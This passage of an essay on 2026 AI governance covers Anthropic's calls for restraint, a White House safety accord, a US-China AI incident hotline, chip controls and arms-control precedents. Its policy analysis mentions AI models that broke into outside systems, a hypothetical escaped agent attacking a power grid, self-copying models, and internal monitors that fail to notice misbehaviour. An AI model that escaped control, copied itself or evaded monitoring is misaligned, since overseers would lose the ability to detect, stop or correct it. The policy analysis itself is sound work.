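The timing of the companies' calls for restraint has also made people suspicious. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially to sell shares at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion only days before its June statement. A warning that its AI might soon improve itself could persuade investors that its technology was extremely valuable. Axios expected critics to accuse Amodei of using frightening scenarios as marketing or proposing strict rules to protect Anthropic's position.

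Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can cause a race to the bottom. But he noted in September that Anthropic was winning that race while preparing to go public, and argued that the industry should not regulate itself. A rule that slowed every company equally would tend to keep the leading company ahead. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made a similar objection from a very different political position when he called the November plan "regulatory capture".

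Parts of the companies' proposals are hard to explain as attempts to keep out competitors. Lehane wants safety requirements to apply only to the few well-funded companies at the frontier, not to startups. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum standard that states can usually exceed, which would expose Anthropic to stricter rules. He also says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. The training delay is one example, though its cost to investors is uncertain. Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on the day Amodei announced it.

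Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for rules that somebody else would write and enforce, and have also asked the public to trust their own judgement about when to stop. A company's motives matter more when it asks for trust than when it asks for outside rules.

On 18 November, the Center for AI Safety, where Hendrycks works, organised the broadest criticism, a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its signers accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision to drop the unilateral commitment to pause. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker, Tegmark, and some people who want AI development to go faster.

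In an essay 12 days later, Amodei defended the company's strategy as an imperfect attempt to lead and be careful at the same time. The six-week delay and the outside evaluators partly support him, because both constrain Anthropic now. But they don't replace the promise Anthropic withdrew. Its policy doesn't clearly require it to wait if its next safeguards aren't ready when a rival is about to release a more capable model.

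## What governments have done, and what arms control shows

Companies can ask for shared rules, as Amodei and Altman did in 2026, but only governments can impose them at home or negotiate them with China. By December the United States had reached a voluntary safety agreement with its own companies, agreed with China to open a channel for reporting AI incidents, and tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to chips. Neither government had promised to limit how capable its AI becomes.

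### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" as its name for all AI, so the term covers far more than superintelligence.) The signers were Amodei for Anthropic, Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of controls and audits for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

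1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should also keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

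The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. None of this creates a legal duty. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves, although the text allows for laws later. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Sacks, Trump's adviser, presented it as proof the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

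Several layers of oversight are better than one if they fail for different reasons. Suppose that the internal team, the outside auditor and the board committee each miss 30 percent of serious faults. If they miss them independently, only 2.7 percent of those faults get past all three. But the auditor and the committee depend heavily on what the internal team records. If the company's monitors don't notice that a model is misbehaving, the other two may have no evidence of it to review.

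The main argument for the accord is that it didn't have to wait for an international treaty, which could take years. The six signers include all three companies at the American frontier, and they could start work the day they signed, without China's consent. Domestic audits could also help prepare for a treaty, since Belfield's plan for international standards starts with national ones.

This is a good argument for signing the accord, but not for relying on it alone. The accord addresses faults inside each company, but not the pressure that rivals put on one another. None of its layers limits capability or requires anyone to pause. A foreign government also has little reason to rely on a promise that American courts can't enforce.

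### The hotline with China

Xi Jinping had finished a state visit to the United States four days before the accord. American and Chinese officials had discussed AI during trade talks shortly before he arrived, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The White House's fact sheet on the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, along with a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

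The Chinese account is almost the same. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists the AI dialogue and the incident channel seventh. It adds that the two countries' armed forces will sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". According to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026), Beijing called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reported that Xi said AI must develop under human control, whereas Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity.

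Neither government's announcement defined an incident or named the officials who would answer a call. Even so, a hotline could make some dangerous mistakes less likely. If an escaped American AI agent attacked a Chinese power company, American officials could explain that nobody had ordered the attack and help to stop it. In the earlier example of governments watching for a rival's attempt to win alone, about 70 percent of alarms were false. If a hotline cleared up half of those false alarms, 54 percent of the remaining alarms would be false. A hotline would help less with real attempts, because a government trying to win in secret would use it to deny the attempt.

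By October, officials were discussing whether Trump and Xi's next meeting could produce cooperation on AI, according to unnamed sources in The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). The two leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that AI should have at least "minimum guardrails". Trump said they hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant, and he spoke against strong regulation the same day, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

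Trump and Xi were a little more specific about war. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both sides had agreed that neither should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). President Biden and Xi had agreed in 2024 that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers more kinds of attack but is vaguer. Neither government has explained how it will work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. An officer who spends ten seconds approving a list of AI-chosen targets is involved in some sense, and a rival couldn't tell how long the review took.

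Neither government wants its own AI to start a war, so this promise is an easy one to make, and each may keep it anyway. A limit on AI research would be much harder to agree on, because each side would have to give up something it wanted.

### Chip controls during the talks

The American rule on overseas data centres took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The Commerce Department had issued it three days earlier, as Trump left for Asia, according to Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*. The department said it wanted to stop companies from avoiding existing restrictions by renting chips in other countries (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026).

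The rule also requires licences for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because chips sent there could end up elsewhere, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Qualifying American companies operating in those countries are exempt.

Bessent treated the controls and the talks as separate matters. He said that competition over AI would not affect the military understanding, and that a technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Xi met Trump despite the new rule, so chip controls don't prevent every kind of agreement. But the Shenzhen agreements required China to give up almost nothing. China might be much less willing to admit inspectors to its data centres while the United States was trying to keep them short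 of chips.

The controls could also help negotiations. They protect the American lead, which gives Washington more time to negotiate, and Washington could offer to relax the controls in return for inspections. The new rule requires data centres serving Chinese companies to identify who is using their chips, which is some of the information that inspectors would need.

For such an offer to work, China must want the chips and the president must be able to deliver them. The best chip that China can now buy under licence is Nvidia's H200, but Bessent said China had ordered few of them because it was trying to build its own. Permission to buy more H200s would therefore be a weak reward. Bessent also thought Chinese chip makers were probably many years behind. If he is right, China may still want better American chips. Some senators want Congress to review licences for advanced chip sales to China,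 which would make American threats to withhold chips more believable but weaken promises to supply them.

### Preparing powers before a crisis

In a March 2026 paper for the British think tank Chatham House, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues argued that a crisis might be necessary before governments would accept serious limits. In their view, the United States has no reason to accept international limits when it can regulate its companies at home, and China can't accept outsiders examining its companies' model weights. They think a disaster could make these objections seem less important, but would leave governments little time to work out a response, so governments should prepare one now.

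The proposal has a domestic and an international part. At home, each government would pass a law granting emergency powers that take effect automatically when a defined trigger occurs. Officials could then demand data from companies, temporarily restrict the companies' activities and contact other governments. Courts and public reporting would guard against abuse. For example, a law might allow a one-week shutdown of any model that had copied itself outside its developer's control.

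Internationally, governments would agree in advance on the main duties in a draft treaty and leave other sections open to adapt to the particular crisis. Wilkinson and colleagues cite the 2016 amendment to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which phases down refrigerant gases called HFCs. An American-led draft was ready years before countries agreed to the amendment. MacAskill and MIRI have written draft treaties for AI, but governments haven't agreed to the duties in them.

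A crisis doesn't always bring governments together. Wilkinson and colleagues found that the 2008 financial crisis led to lasting reforms because it hurt all the major powers, its causes were fairly clear, and institutions with enough authority already existed. COVID-19 killed millions of people but produced few new mechanisms for cooperation. Governments argued about its origin and blamed one another, and the World Health Organization couldn't enforce its advice. An AI disaster that hurt the United States and seemed to come from a Chinese model could easily divide governments as COVID-19 did.

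The events of 2026 were a small test of this idea. Basu describes the White House accord as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far, in which models had broken into outside systems. No emergency law was ready, and the result was a short voluntary text. A prepared law might have led to more, or it might have made no difference, since Trump opposes strong regulation. But a trigger written into law would be useful precisely because it wouldn't depend on the president's views at the time.

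Such a plan works best if AI causes a serious but limited disaster before it becomes too powerful to control. In a fast takeoff, the first unmistakable crisis might come too late, so governments would need triggers based on earlier signs, such as the automation of AI research. Those are harder to define than a disaster.

### The Baruch Plan of 1946

Governments have faced a similar choice with earlier weapons. In 1946 the United States was the only nuclear power, with about nine bombs by the middle of the year. A committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer as its most influential adviser, studied how to share control of the technology. It concluded that inspections alone would fail because the same uranium and plants could serve power stations or bombs. It proposed that an international authority own the mines and the dangerous plants.

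The authority would spread its plants among several countries. If one country seized those on its territory, the others would have clear warning and plants of their own. *AI 2040* and MacAskill's plan for an AGI project would place data centres in different countries for a similar reason.

The financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the United Nations in June. In his version, violators would face swift punishment, which no country could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the system of control was working. The Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, in which countries would ban nuclear weapons and destroy them within three months, then work out the controls. The great powers would keep their vetoes.

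Each side wanted the other to take the larger risk first. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its mines and laboratories to foreigners while the United States still had its bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check what Soviet scientists were doing. The Americans would also have kept their knowledge of how to build more.

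The United States continued its nuclear weapons program during the talks. It tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July, and in August Congress passed a law that stopped the sharing of nuclear secrets even with Britain, a wartime partner. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan couldn't work without Soviet consent, and no inspections ever took place under it. Soviet physicists had started their first reactor days before the vote, and they tested a bomb in 1949.

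Historians disagree about whether Stalin would have accepted any plan. He already had a large bomb project and spies inside the American one, and he didn't want foreign inspectors in the Soviet Union. The American tests and secrecy can't have helped, but they may not have changed the result.

The leader in AI could face the same problem of who goes first. If the United States offered to share control only once Chinese companies had stopped their most advanced training, China would have reason to distrust the offer, as Moscow distrusted Baruch's. The atomic plan was imaginable partly because making material for a bomb required large plants, whereas a government could hide a copy of a finished AI model on a few drives and claim to have deleted it. The American lead over China is now months rather than years, so China has less to gain from an offer to share, but the United States would also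 be giving up less.

### Giving up biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its biological research to defence. The United States had one of the most advanced programmes in the world, and Nixon didn't wait for the Soviet Union to do the same. The United States lost little by acting alone, because its nuclear weapons could already deter a biological attack. Advisers had also warned that poorer countries might learn from American research how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

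Britain had proposed a treaty against biological weapons a few months before Nixon's announcement, but the Soviet Union insisted on dealing with chemical weapons at the same time. It dropped this condition in March 1971, 16 months after the announcement. Countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, and it came into force in 1975. Nixon's decision probably made agreement easier, since it removed any suspicion that the United States wanted to ban other countries' weapons and keep its own.

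The convention didn't provide for routine inspections. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Around the time the convention was completed, Soviet leaders secretly expanded their biological weapons programme and hid much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make civilian medicines. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

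In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had encouraged the American decision of 1969, found this explanation plausible in the 1980s. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he led a team that mapped where the victims had been and found most of them in a narrow zone downwind of the site. A senior scientist had defected to Britain in 1989 and described the Soviet programme, and President Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

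Without inspections, the United States also couldn't prove that it had stopped. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were still making biological weapons in secret. A government that slows its AI research alone could have the same problem, and a rival that doubts the slowdown is real has no reason to copy it.

AI research resembles biology in that civilian and military work use the same methods, a small team can make an important discovery, and a government could hide a project inside an ordinary company, though large training runs are easier to find than a germ laboratory. But Nixon gave up biological weapons that his generals hardly needed, whereas advanced AI earns its developers billions of dollars and many officials expect it to decide the next war.

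### The nuclear cuts of 1991

By September 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had roughly similar numbers of long-range nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union probably had more short-range ones, but Western estimates of how many it had ranged from about 12,000 to almost 22,000. The Soviet Union was also breaking up, and after hardliners tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev in August, American officials worried that unauthorized people might get hold of some of these weapons.

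On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads for its short-range ground-based missiles, about 2,000 weapons. It would also remove short-range nuclear weapons from its ships and take its bombers off alert. He asked Gorbachev to respond in kind, and eight days later Gorbachev announced similar steps and added some of his own. The START treaty on long-range weapons, by contrast, had taken nine years to negotiate.

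The two leaders signed no agreement, and their announcements didn't provide for inspections, but the results were substantial. The United States destroyed the ground-based weapons, and by May 1992 the short-range weapons stationed in the other Soviet republics were back in Russia. Nobody outside Russia knows exactly how many of these weapons it destroyed, and the US government later concluded that Moscow had not kept all of its promises.

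Bush and Gorbachev built on existing cooperation. American and Soviet inspectors had been visiting each other's missile sites since 1988 under an earlier treaty. Both leaders also wanted to get rid of many of these weapons, which had lost most of their purpose when the Soviet alliance in Eastern Europe broke up.

The American and Chinese governments might also be able to act this quickly on AI. For example, the United States could ban AI research that runs without human involvement and invite China to do the same. But Bush could give orders to his own armed forces, whereas a president would probably need a new law to stop private companies from doing profitable research. Compliance would also be harder to check, because satellite images can show ships and missile bases but not whether people are supervising the AI in a data centre.

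### Whether going first helps

The three cases differ in what the United States did before it had an agreement:

| | Baruch Plan, 1946 | Biological weapons, 1969 | Nuclear cuts, 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who led** | The United States, the only nuclear power | The United States was among the leaders | Roughly level in long-range weapons |
| **What the United States did first** | Offered to share control later, and kept its bombs | Gave up its weapons unconditionally | Announced cuts and asked for a response |
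| **What inspectors checked** | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing under the pledges themselves |
| **What followed** | Deadlock and a Soviet bomb | A treaty, which the Soviet Union secretly broke | Soviet cuts within days, not all of them confirmed |

In both cases where the United States held back first, the Soviet Union agreed to something it had not accepted before. This is some evidence that one side's restraint can help bring about an agreement, but it isn't strong, because there were also other pressures to agree. In 1969 Britain had already proposed a treaty, and in 1991 the Soviet Union was collapsing. A longer list of cases might also include unilateral steps that rivals ignored.

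Neither case shows that restraint makes a rival keep its word. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded the programme it had promised to end. In 1991 both sides wanted most of the cuts for their own reasons, so they were less tempted to cheat. Unilateral restraint in AI is therefore most likely to work on things both governments already fear, such as AI that can launch weapons by itself. Limits on profitable research would need inspections from the start.

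The cases give even less support to the idea that a leader can push ahead first and negotiate from strength later. The United States tried something like this in 1946 and didn't get an agreement, although another approach might have failed too. Its secrecy also cut Britain off from American research, and Britain decided in 1947 to build its own bomb, which it tested in 1952. The new chip rule could similarly push buyers in Singapore or Brazil toward Chinese suppliers, which would leave the United States in control of fewer of the chips that an agreement would have to count.

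No leader in these cases gave up its most important advantage. Nixon and Bush kept the long-range nuclear weapons on which American security depended, and Baruch offered to give up the bomb only after everyone else had accepted controls. We therefore can't learn much from these three precedents about a company or government stopping short of superintelligence while it was ahead.
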